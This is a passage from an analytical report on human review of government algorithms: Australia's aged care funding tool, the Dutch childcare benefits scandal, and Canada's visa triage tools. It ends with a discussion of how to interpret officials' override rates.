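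The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because regression equations are easy to inspect once published, but the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers of the calculation and not the equations in the third. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results.

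The Ombudsman did not test whether the funding levels were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, but still recommended that delegates have the power to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The recommendation does not depend on an error rate, because even an accurate tool will sometimes get a case badly wrong and somebody needs the power to correct it.

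### The escalation route and the bill

The government made its first concession in June 2026, when it let delegates send a completed assessment back to the assessor to correct mistakes. HelloCare reports that if the corrected version gives a different level, the assessor's manager decides which result is more appropriate. The change doesn't help when the answers are right but the level is still wrong.

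The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to go further. It would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's output, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Senate passed it on 2 July 2026. Only the governing Labor party opposed it.

On the same morning, Rae announced an escalation route. If a delegate accepts the assessor's answers but thinks the tool has not captured a person's needs, the delegate can refer the case to the head of the department, who can depart from the result. In October, Parliament legislated for a version of this route, which starts on 11 January 2027. It lets an official acting for the department accept an assessor's advice that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, and then use another, clinically informed approach.

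Rae insists that escalation and override are "importantly different". The main difference is that escalation gives the discretion to a small central team instead of assessors across the country. That team would probably be more consistent, which addresses part of the government's concern. But escalation adds a step for people who may be deteriorating, and it covers only complex cases. In July, Rae also said that assessment organisations, not families, should start the process.

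Rae has not adopted the Ombudsman's broader proposal. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for human override in late November, in an interim report that linked the tool's scoring to delays in care and premature admissions to hospital and residential care. Ruston's bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government is blocking it, according to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot change an ongoing home care level.

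### Who makes more mistakes?

Some critics argue from the tool's design that it must often be wrong, which is a reason to measure its accuracy but not an estimate of it. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that the error rates of the tool's 11 clinical tests compound when it combines them. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹). But assessors do not use every test on everyone, and a small error in one score may not move a person to a different level.

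To measure whether overrides would reduce errors, the department could have a panel of experienced clinicians reassess a quality-assurance sample without seeing the tool's results. It could also ask the original assessor to write down a level before running the algorithm. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 people, the panel disagrees with the tool in 150 cases and assessors would have overridden it in 100. If 70 of those overrides correct a wrong level and 30 replace a correct level with a wrong one, the number of errors falls from 150 to 110. If those proportions are reversed, it rises to 190.

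The department would also need to know the size and direction of the errors, because preventing a few disastrous underestimates may justify some unnecessary upgrades. To test the claim about consistency, it could send two assessors separately to the same people and compare how much their results differ with and without an override. Clinicians on a panel can be wrong too, so it would help to follow people for a year and see who ended up in hospital or residential care.

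Some of this would take little work. The override function already asks for a reason, so the department could let assessors record disagreements even if these had no effect on funding. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, officials could not tell them. The department also has more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25, when people still chose the funding levels. It could run the current algorithm on those answers, where they are detailed enough, and have clinicians examine the cases where the algorithm and the assessor differ most.

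The government has commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. The escalation route should have produced some second opinions by then, but only on cases where an assessor noticed a problem and a delegate referred it, so they cannot show how many errors both of them missed.

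## Why did human review not stop the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications could release the money if they found nothing wrong with an application the software had flagged. Australia's aged care assessors have no similar power. Yet the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018 and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023).

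The reviewers did not know why the software had flagged a case, and the rules they worked under turned small mistakes into enormous debts. Officials also pursued whole groups of families that the software had not flagged.

### A benefit paid before anyone checks it

The scheme dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that it covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and 33.3% for those with high incomes.

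The tax authority's benefits division pays in advance, based on details the parent supplies. After the year ends, it works out the final amount and reclaims any excess. Parents have the money when the nursery's bills arrive, but a mistake can grow for a year or more before anyone notices. Poorer families get larger benefits, so they also end up owing more.

A criminal gang exploited this system by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. The benefits division had focused more on fraud since 2011, and this case strengthened that focus. Amnesty adds that the tax authority had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue doubtful debts.

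### How the model picked applications

The fullest account of the software is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The division's main system automatically calculated each award and prepared a draft decision. Before the system turned the drafts into formal decisions and payments each month, a second program, the risk classification model, selected some for an official to check.

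The division began using the model in 2013. Developers trained it on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and they kept adding new ones. The resulting scorecard assigned points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance from the family's home to the nursery. The total gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The division also said it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8, so the number may have varied.

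One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign applicants got a higher risk score, although nationality alone could not bring anyone's score near the top. The law requires foreign applicants to live in the country lawfully, but no indicator covered that. A Ghanaian nurse with a valid residence permit and a complete application would have scored higher than a Dutch colleague with the same family situation, income and nursery.

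Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) reports that the finance minister later explained that the indicator came from the findings of earlier checks. If officials had checked foreigners more often or more strictly in the past, the model would have learned that bias. The division dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

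### What the reviewing official knew

An official who received a flagged application could check the data, phone the parent, write to ask for evidence or invite the parent to a service counter. If everything was in order, the official released the payment with any arrears. But the tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the official "does not know why the system selects a case".

The official therefore knew that an application was suspicious but not why. The score might have come from the distance to the nursery, the number of children or the parent's nationality. Without a specific concern to check, an official would be tempted to ask for everything and keep looking until something turned up. The official also could not tell the parent what the problem was. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer.

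Hiding some of the risk indicators from reviewers can be justified, because an official who saw "not Dutch" on the screen might have become more suspicious. Britain hides such information with its advances model, but British caseworkers cannot tell whether the model generated a referral, whereas Dutch officials knew that the system had selected the case. If reviewers cannot see the indicators, somebody else has to check that the indicators are fair. Amnesty found that the Dutch tax authority had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it.

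### From a small shortfall to a €13,500 debt

A flag usually delayed the payment first. The division could hold the money back while it waited for documents, and the parent still had to pay the nursery. If the official then found even a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share of the cost, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits.

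Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000 and a mother on a low income is entitled to a benefit covering 90% of it, or €13,500. She must pay the other €1,500 but manages only €1,000. The missing €500 is one-thirtieth of the bill, so a proportional rule would reduce her benefit by one-thirtieth, or €450. Under the strict rule, she was entitled to nothing and had to repay €13,500. A well-off parent with the same bill and the same shortfall would have had to repay about €5,000, because the state had contributed only a third of the cost.

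The next step needed no human judgement. If the tax authority had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, it automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty, the tax authority used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. The size of a debt is very weak evidence of whether someone meant to cheat, especially under a rule that turned a €500 shortfall into a debt of €13,500.

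So the mother had to pay the whole sum at once. Families in her position lost jobs and homes, and some couples divorced. Bouwmeester adds that the tax authority could impose fines of up to 100% of the supposed fraud.

The model was meant to find incorrect applications, so her case would have counted as a success once the official confirmed that hers was incorrect. More careful reviewers would have found more missing signatures and reclaimed more money. To protect her, an official would have needed time to telephone her and permission to let her pay the missing €500.

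### Lists and marks that officials misread

The tax authority also recorded suspicions of fraud in a blacklist called the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV). This database contained about 270,000 people, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that when staff in two tax directorates investigated an entry, they generally did not record the outcome in the database, so people they had cleared could still appear to be suspects. That finding does not cover the benefits division, but several divisions used the same database.

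In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analyse these records with a method from safety engineering. It treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should have kept the system within safe limits, rather than of a single part. The paper identifies three such failures.

The first problem was a lack of coordination. Divisions added and updated entries in the shared database using different standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had registered a suspicion, changed it or acted on it. An official who reads "suspected of fraud" needs to know whether the label came from a finished investigation or an anonymous tip.

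The second failure involved another list, the monitoring list, of people the tax authority suspected of fraud or gross negligence. People stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. The risk models flagged any new signal about a listed person and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, developers also used data from the list to train and test the models.

Checking listed people more often creates a feedback loop. Suppose 1,000 listed people and 1,000 unlisted people make mistakes equally often, in 10% of their applications. If officials check 500 of the listed people and 100 of the unlisted people, they will find about 50 mistakes among the listed and 10 among the unlisted. A model trained on those results, with every unchecked application counted as correct, would rate listed people as five times as risky. Officials would then check them even more, and even careful reviewers could miss the pattern.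 A quality-assurance sample covering both groups would have revealed it.

The third failure was a misunderstanding about a tick box labelled "1x1". The tax authority ticked it by default, before any manual assessment, for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return. It meant that the case needed a further look. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and believed that it marked proven fraud. They therefore refused those people a personal payment plan because of a fraud decision that no person had made.

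Enbergs and colleagues take much of this from a 2021 study by the consultancy PwC, and in their short paper they do not estimate how many parents each failure harmed. They do explain how officials could review cases at several stages without any of them correcting an earlier mistake.

### Searching for fraud by nationality

In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to catch people who organised benefit fraud. It often investigated childcare agencies. A tip might come from the police or a local health service, or from several people's accounts being used from the same internet address. Staff then collected data on everyone connected with the tip, including their nationality, and met every two weeks to decide what to do next. They had no fixed policy for these decisions and relied mainly on experience.

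Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes two cases from 2014 in which staff searched for everyone of a particular nationality. In one, tax officials had noticed false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns came from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and the officials suspected that someone was taking advantage of these people. The benefits division then searched for all Ghanaian benefit recipients and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The regulator could not establish why the division searched for the whole group. The division's own analysis found no clear link between abuse and nationality, and the tax authority says it took no further action against the group.

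In the other case, two identity numbers from an old fraud investigation had become active again. Staff retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. They classed 246 as risky and decided to summon them by letter to a service counter.

People chose these targets. The regulator reports that staff did not use the model to select the cases, although they occasionally looked up risk scores to add information to a tip. Amnesty quotes officials calling families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". A rule requiring human involvement would not have helped these parents, because humans had started the investigation.

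### Why the courts and regulators acted so late

Parents could appeal, but judges applied the same rule as the tax authority, and parents often lost. For years the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted that a parent who had not paid the full contribution lost the whole benefit. It changed course only on 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could award benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid and could weigh the consequences before demanding money back. In Australia, by contrast, most tribunal members who examined Robodebt's averaging rejected it, but the department ignored them.

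Bouwmeester argues that weak control by parliament and the courts helped the scandal start and last so long. The National Ombudsman gave a clear warning in August 2017, in a report on the tax authority's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The Ombudsman began investigating the risk profiles in February 2018 but dropped the inquiry that December.

The data protection authority was slow partly because the tax authority misinformed it. In July 2017 the tax authority wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits division admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. In January 2020 the division's system still held the second nationality of 110,000 Dutch citizens. The data protection authority also could not find out how often staff had run monthly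 searches by nationality, because an employee had deleted the searches, citing privacy rules.

The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 for keeping those second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model and using it to look for organised fraud. It found the last two practices discriminatory as well as unlawful. The minister accepted the findings. In April 2022, the regulator imposed a €3.7 million fine for the blacklist, which had run from November 2013 to February 2020, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). That fine included €1 million for having no legal basis, €750,000 for incorrect and outdated entries, and €450,000 for waiting more than a year to ask the tax authority's own privacy supervisor about the risks, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black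 list’*.

A parliamentary committee investigated the scandal in 2020 and concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In February 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and warned that something similar could happen again.

### Was the model the main cause?

Amnesty argues that the model was a form of racial profiling and that parents could not defend themselves because it was so opaque. The Dutch government replied that a yes-or-no question about citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This defence is weak because the question raised the scores of people who were not Dutch, and the regulator also found it discriminatory.

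But discrimination by the model does not explain most of the harm. If officials received 100 applications a month, they checked about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018, far fewer than the 26,000 parents in Bouwmeester's estimate. They may have checked more because of the division's policy on scores above 0.8, but some of the parents they checked must also have been unharmed. Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

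The data protection authority found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they also held another, though Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted minorities with a second nationality. Dutch citizens with a second nationality were at greater risk from the fraud team, which did ask for information about second nationalities.

Public administration researchers Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak look beyond the model and stress the links between agencies' rules and records. Through these links, one organisation's label can restrict what officials elsewhere can do for a person. The misread tick box, for example, harmed people because debt collectors acted on a mark that another office had made for a different purpose.

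Even without the nationality indicator, the mother who was €500 short would have owed €13,500 if anyone had checked her file. If the law had clearly required proportional repayment, she would have owed €450 and could probably have paid it. Foreign parents would still have faced more delays and more demands for documents, which is a serious wrong, but far fewer families would have been ruined. Discrimination by both software and officials helps explain who was harmed, but the strict rule and the automatic label best explain why the harm was so severe.

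### Paying the victims

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 44,000 people received money. The minimum payment is €30,000, which about 60% of recognised victims received, and the average is about €40,400. The government had paid out more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to its answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house.

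Parents can also claim for further damage, such as harm to their health, but settlement is slow. A foundation that handles many of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to settle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The government will probably miss that deadline. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

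In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven closely involved sources, that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised these parents as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Records of such letters existed for many of them, but politicians responsible for the compensation scheme assumed the records were incomplete and did not let the officials assessing claims use them. Government auditors have since found the records accurate.

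The government's caution is understandable, since it had spent years demanding documents from parents and disbelieving them. A parent who received a letter could still have lost everything over a missing signature, so a record of the letter does not prove that the parent was treated fairly. Even so, 20,000 mistaken awards at €30,000 each would come to at least €600 million.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion about the number of mistaken awards without reassessing every file. Officials could estimate the share of mistaken awards to within about five percentage points by reassessing a random sample of 400 of the 44,000 files, using the letter records.

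## Does Canada's visa triage tool leave officers free to decide?

Canada's visitor visa tool picks out applications that look easy to approve and leaves the rest to officers, whereas the Dutch software picked out benefit applications that looked wrong. The Canadian tool cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

That makes it much less dangerous than a fraud flag, because an honest applicant whom the tool fails to approve still gets an ordinary review. An officer who knows that the tool did not approve a file may still read it more suspiciously. Officers are free to approve such files, but there is little evidence on whether they use that freedom as they would have without the tool.

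### How the tool handles an application

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps the tool's rules secret to prevent fraud but has described the process in outline. It began using the tool in 2018 for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it added a model for applications from everywhere else, according to its briefing note for the minister, *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026).

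Suppose Mei, who lives in Chengdu, applies online to visit her daughter in Toronto. The tool first checks her application against rules that experienced officers wrote to identify complex cases. If a rule flags it, the application goes straight to an officer without analysis by the model, according to a brief to Parliament by Bellissimo Law Group.

Otherwise, the application goes on to rules that software learned from past decisions. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on released government documents, describes the method as a decision tree. The software uses either-or questions to split past applicants into smaller and smaller groups, in order to find groups in which officers nearly always reached the same decision.

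In an invented example, the tree sorts past applicants by whether they had visited Canada in the past ten years, then by whether they had left on time, then by whether they owned a home. Suppose 5,000 of them gave the same answers as Mei, and officers approved 4,950, or 99%. If that rate is above the department's confidence threshold, and its lawyers and officers accept the rule, the tool can approve the eligibility of anyone who fits it. Eligibility includes whether Mei is likely to leave Canada when her visit ends.

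The tool sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity. It approves eligibility for those in the low group. An officer then checks them for security and criminal concerns, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. Officers assess the other two groups in full. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says the department could assess eligibility 87% faster for non-complex files.

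Most visitors who do not need a visa must get an electronic travel authorisation before flying to Canada, and the department's software can approve some of these without an officer, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visitor visa method in 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the council praised the decision tree as transparent but recommended experiments with more complex methods, such as neural networks. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. That was sensible, because lawyers and officers need to be able to read a rule in order to vet it.

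A readable rule can still repeat past mistakes. If officers refused many honest applicants from one country, few groups of applicants from there would reach the threshold, and more of the next applicants would go to full review. The department's past decisions may well contain such mistakes. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in approval rates as low as 27% for French-speaking African students. Those students were applying for study permits, which the visitor visa tool does not handle, but officers in the same department decided their applications.

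### Chinook is a different tool

Critics have sometimes confused the triage tool with Chinook, an Excel-based program that the department has used since 2018. Chinook copies information from the department's case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can view many applications on one screen. It contains no AI and does not recommend decisions. Officers may use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits.

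Meurrens Law describes a court affidavit in which the department explained that officers can also use Chinook to complete administrative steps in batches. They can create "risk indicators" and word flags to pick out applications of possible concern. Chinook can also generate notes giving reasons for a refusal. When officers open it, they see a warning that it does not replace reading the documents, and that they should write their own note if the generated one does not match their reasons.

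Chinook could affect an officer's judgement more than the triage tool does. It determines what the officer sees first, and it makes a standard refusal quicker to write than one that discusses the applicant's evidence. An officer who relied on Chinook's spreadsheet could miss an employer's letter confirming that the applicant had a job to return to. The department says that Chinook shows the same information as the case system and that officers must review that system anyway, but this requirement is not evidence that they do.

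IRCC could not check whether officers refuse more people when they use Chinook. In its *Inquiry of Ministry* (2022), a reply to a member of Parliament, the department said that Chinook was optional and that it could not identify which applications officers had processed with it. It also said it had given the minister no briefing notes on Chinook since 2015. The department's public list of tools includes a spreadsheet aid that matches Chinook's description, and its impact assessment is still "in progress".

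### What the safeguards can detect

Canadian federal departments use a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment to rate an automated system's impact from level I to level IV. The department rated the visitor visa tool at level II, or moderate. Federal rules allow a level II system to make decisions without direct human involvement, so the department does more than the rating requires by leaving the final decision to an officer.

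The questionnaire contains little that outsiders can check. Das and colleagues counted 65 risk questions, only nine of which asked for a long written answer. The department reported having procedures for testing bias and recording overrides, but many of the supporting documents are not public. It also judged that the tool would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because the tool can only approve applications.

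As a safeguard, visitor visa officers do not see the tool's analysis or know its sorting rules. This makes it harder for them to defer to the software, but they can still infer some of its results from the files they receive. An officer who gets a file only for an admissibility check knows that its eligibility has already been approved. An officer who gets a file for full review can guess that the tool did not approve it. The department's training also implies that officers can sometimes tell. IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2024) says the department teaches them that the lack of an automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse.

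Sorting also changes the mix of files an officer sees. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 of them qualify, so an officer should refuse one in five. If the tool approves 500 of those who qualify, the officer is left with 300 applicants who qualify and 200 who do not, and should now refuse two in five. An officer who reviews these files every day may come to expect a problem in each one, even without seeing a label or a score.

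Officers who handle work permits inside Canada see the triage result in a spreadsheet, next to key facts from the application. These tools use only rules that staff wrote, with no machine learning. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department trains officers not to let the result influence them, and the user manual states that the groups give no guidance on a client's risk. The manual's claim is hard to believe, because the same assessment lists known concerns about admissibility among the sorting criteria. An experienced officer could work out that one group contains more of those cases than another.

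Training is a weak safeguard here because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. It also produces no data on whether it worked, but the department could find out by hiding the triage result from a random half of its officers for a few months and comparing their refusal rates with those of the other half.

The department also gathers evidence by sending a percentage of the visitor visa tool's automatic approvals for full human review. For work permits, it checks whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools. These checks can show that a tool approves applications too easily, for example because a rule approves people whose bank statements would have worried an officer.

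Reviews of the tool's approvals cannot detect wrongful refusals among the files sorted as complex. Suppose the tool approves the eligibility of 4,000 people out of 10,000, and officers review 200 of those approvals and agree with 196. The department can report 98% agreement. Officers refuse 2,000 of the other 6,000 applicants, and 300 of those refusals are wrong. None of the 300 could have been in the sample, so the agreement rate would be 98% however many refusals were wrong.

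The work permit assessment therefore overstates this check by describing it as ensuring that the tools have not introduced bias. A tool can approve only people who deserve approval and still leave out equally deserving people from a particular country. To find wrongful refusals, the department would need to run quality assurance on a sample of refusals.

### The audit of the spousal tool

The best independent evidence on Canadian triage concerns a similar tool, used since April 2021 for people living in Canada who apply for permanent residence as the spouse or partner of a citizen or permanent resident. The tool approves eligibility in straightforward cases and sends the rest to officers, who also make the final decision on every application.

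The department had done much of what the federal rules required before launch. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) records that the department tested the tool's results, arranged a peer review, analysed the effects on different groups and planned checks on whether the tool's decisions matched those an officer would make. The department planned to use the time saved on easy cases to speed up the harder ones, so that both kinds of case would take about equally long.

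It did not work out that way. The auditors compared the two groups in 2022:

| | Tool approved eligibility | Officer assessed eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Applications finalised | 67% | 51% |
| Applications left waiting | 33% | 49% |

The true gap may be larger than the reported figure of just under two months. If the averages cover only finalised applications, they leave out people who were still waiting, and the group that officers assessed had more of them.

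The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual review, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Indian and South Korean citizens received automatic approvals more often and had shorter waits than average. The auditors accepted that manual cases may be more complex because of conditions in particular countries. For instance, a Haitian couple might struggle to get a document that a South Korean couple could get easily. But the department had not examined how much of the delay was due to complexity.

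The department also knew that manually processed applications were waiting longer. Canada sets yearly targets for new permanent residents, which help determine how many applications it can finalise. To meet rising targets, officials finalised the automatically approved applications more quickly while the manual ones waited. They had no plan to narrow the gap and did not monitor whether the tool was reducing waiting times for everyone. They already had the data to do so, since the auditors used data from the department's own case system.

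Triage can therefore harm people even if every officer decides independently, because a couple whose application is approved has still waited extra months. None of this evidence shows that officers refused anyone because of the tool. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada did not examine visitor visas, and the effect may be smaller there because visitors do not compete for places under a yearly target. Still, in both programmes, someone has to assign extra officers to the complex files.

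### What the department has done since

The department agreed with the auditors' recommendation to examine the differences in waiting times and reduce them where possible. In IRCC's *Responses to the OAG's Report on Permanent Residents* (2024), it promised to monitor the effects and to move staff to areas that needed them, after further analysis. It also warned that equal waiting times were neither expected nor possible, because manual cases tend to need more documents and checks.

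That is a reasonable point, but it does not establish how large a gap is acceptable. The department could estimate this by comparing the hours of work each kind of application takes. If a manual case needs two more hours of an officer's time and three weeks to obtain a document, complexity cannot explain a delay of several months.

Christiane Fox, then the department's deputy minister, discussed the audit before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts in late 2023. She argued that automation benefits everyone by freeing staff for complex cases, and added, "We just need to demonstrate that clearly."

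The department has since added more tools. In May 2024 it introduced two for spouses and partners applying from overseas, and in November 2025 it published an assessment of another for study permit extensions, according to the Open Government Portal. It has also become more open about some of them. When it launched a tool for working-holiday and similar permits in late 2023, it published a peer review and an analysis of its effects on different groups along with the impact assessment.

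In the February 2026 briefing note, officials listed these projects but gave no figures on whether the gap in waiting times had narrowed. They suggested that the minister, if pressed, say that complexity will always be a key factor in processing times. The department gave the same explanation in 2023, before it had done the analysis it promised.

The same note describes a tool closer to the Dutch risk model, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. Since 2023, IRCC has used it to look for patterns in applications where officers confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, such as by submitting forged documents. IRCC then uses those patterns to choose new temporary residence applications for further verification. It does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications, and the tool does not automatically put a red flag on anyone's file.

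Those are useful precautions against automation bias. They would not prevent a feedback loop like the one the Dutch monitoring list could create, but verifying some applications at random would reveal one.

### What applicants and lawyers report

Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared the visitor visa tool's official documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read and coded the roughly 160 posts (about 5% of the total) in three groups about visitor visas.

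Applicants were trying to work out the rules from one another's results. In the post that gave the paper its title, someone asked about a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The officer cited insufficient funds, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay. Other people shared their waiting times or asked whether a US visa would speed up processing. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to come and support her but feared that another refusal would hurt their later chances.

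The researchers argue that the department's documents make the tool understandable to officials and auditors but not to applicants. They also criticise the assessment for rating the impact as moderate and reversible when a delay can make a parent miss a birth. The second criticism is stronger, because a later visa does not reverse that loss and the Auditor General had already found that triage by the spousal tool was associated with longer waits for some people.

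The study cannot show how the tool affected anyone's application. The people posting did not know how the tool had sorted their files, so a refusal or delay might have had nothing to do with it. Reddit users who post about their visas are also unlikely to be typical applicants, because people whose visas arrived quickly had less reason to ask for advice. The researchers do not treat the posters as representative.

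Lawyers see more files, but mostly from people who have had a problem. Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how a tool classified them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage played a part. The department replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider, but that does not help people who are still waiting for a decision.

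Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, claimed that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application. If that is an average, it does not show how long officers spend on the files they refuse. For example, if officers spent 30 seconds on each of half the files because the tool had already approved eligibility, and three minutes on each of the rest, the average would be one minute and 45 seconds. Even three minutes would be very little time to read bank statements, an employer's letter and evidence of family ties.

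Giving officers more time would be expensive but possible. The department's *Key numbers on Canadian immigration* lists about 1.5 million visitor visa applications finalised from January to July 2026. An extra ten minutes on each would have taken about 250,000 hours, or the work of more than 200 full-time officers over those seven months. The department could reduce the cost by reserving the extra time for files an officer was inclined to refuse.

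Ziaie Moayyed also argued that once a file has a high-risk flag, officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. This is plausible, but she had seen language about risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Either the flags are rare or officers seldom record them. The argument fits Chinook's risk indicators better than the visitor visa tool, because officers do not see that tool's analysis.

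Cassandra Fultz, of the firm DF Immigration, described refusals that called the purpose of a trip inconsistent with a temporary stay but did not discuss the applicant's evidence. Chinook's notes generator could produce such wording, and so could an officer who reuses a stock paragraph. The department does not allow generative AI in decisions on applications, although the Toronto Star reported in March 2026 on an application that was refused after an AI-assisted review invented details of the applicant's job.

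### How independent are the officers?

The tool effectively decides eligibility for routine visitor visas. Officers can overturn its approvals, but they could not work 87% faster if they were reassessing eligibility themselves. The tool's influence favours applicants, and the checks on automatic approvals are well suited to catching mistaken approvals.

Officers have more freedom with the complex files. They receive no score or recommendation, and they can approve anyone who meets the requirements. Neither the auditors nor the Toronto researchers found that officers refuse people because of how the tool sorts them, but neither tested this. The department's safeguards make such an effect less likely but don't measure it. For Chinook, the department's records in 2022 were too poor for even a basic comparison.

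The department could use the automatic approvals it already sends for full review to test whether the files around an application affect officers' decisions. It could randomly place half of 1,000 such files among complex applications and half in a pile that reflects all applications, without telling officers which were the test files. If officers refused 2% of the test files in the mixed pile and 8% of those among the complex files, the surrounding files would be affecting their decisions. A second officer could check each refusal before it took effect, so that nobody was denied a visa because of the experiment.

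## How often do officials overrule the software, and are they right to?

Canadian visa officers can overturn their triage tool's approvals, and Dutch officials could release payments that the software had flagged. Counting overrides shows how often officials use such powers, but the rate is hard to interpret. Reviewers who agree with 98% of a tool's recommendations may have an excellent tool, or they may have stopped reading the files. Reviewers with a high override rate may be overruling a good tool out of prejudice or habit.

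### Why the rate alone proves little

As with Australia's aged care assessors, the important figures are how many overrides would correct a mistake and how many would create one. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 claims into "pay" and "stop" and gets 100 of them wrong. If reviewers override 50 results roughly at random, about 5 overrides will correct a mistake and 45 will create one, so errors will rise to about 140. Careful reviewers could also override 5% of the results but reduce the number of errors.

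When there are only two possible outcomes, every override either fixes an error or makes one. Overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the cases that reviewers overrode. This is hard to achieve with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. The threshold can be lower if some errors are worse than others. If wrongly stopping a payment does three times as much harm as wrongly making one, reviewers should override "stop" whenever the tool has more than a one in four chance of being wrong.

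An agency can apply this test only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, and few agencies know this. Much of the evidence from real offices therefore shows only how often officials disagreed with the software, or how hard it was to disagree.

### Polish job centres

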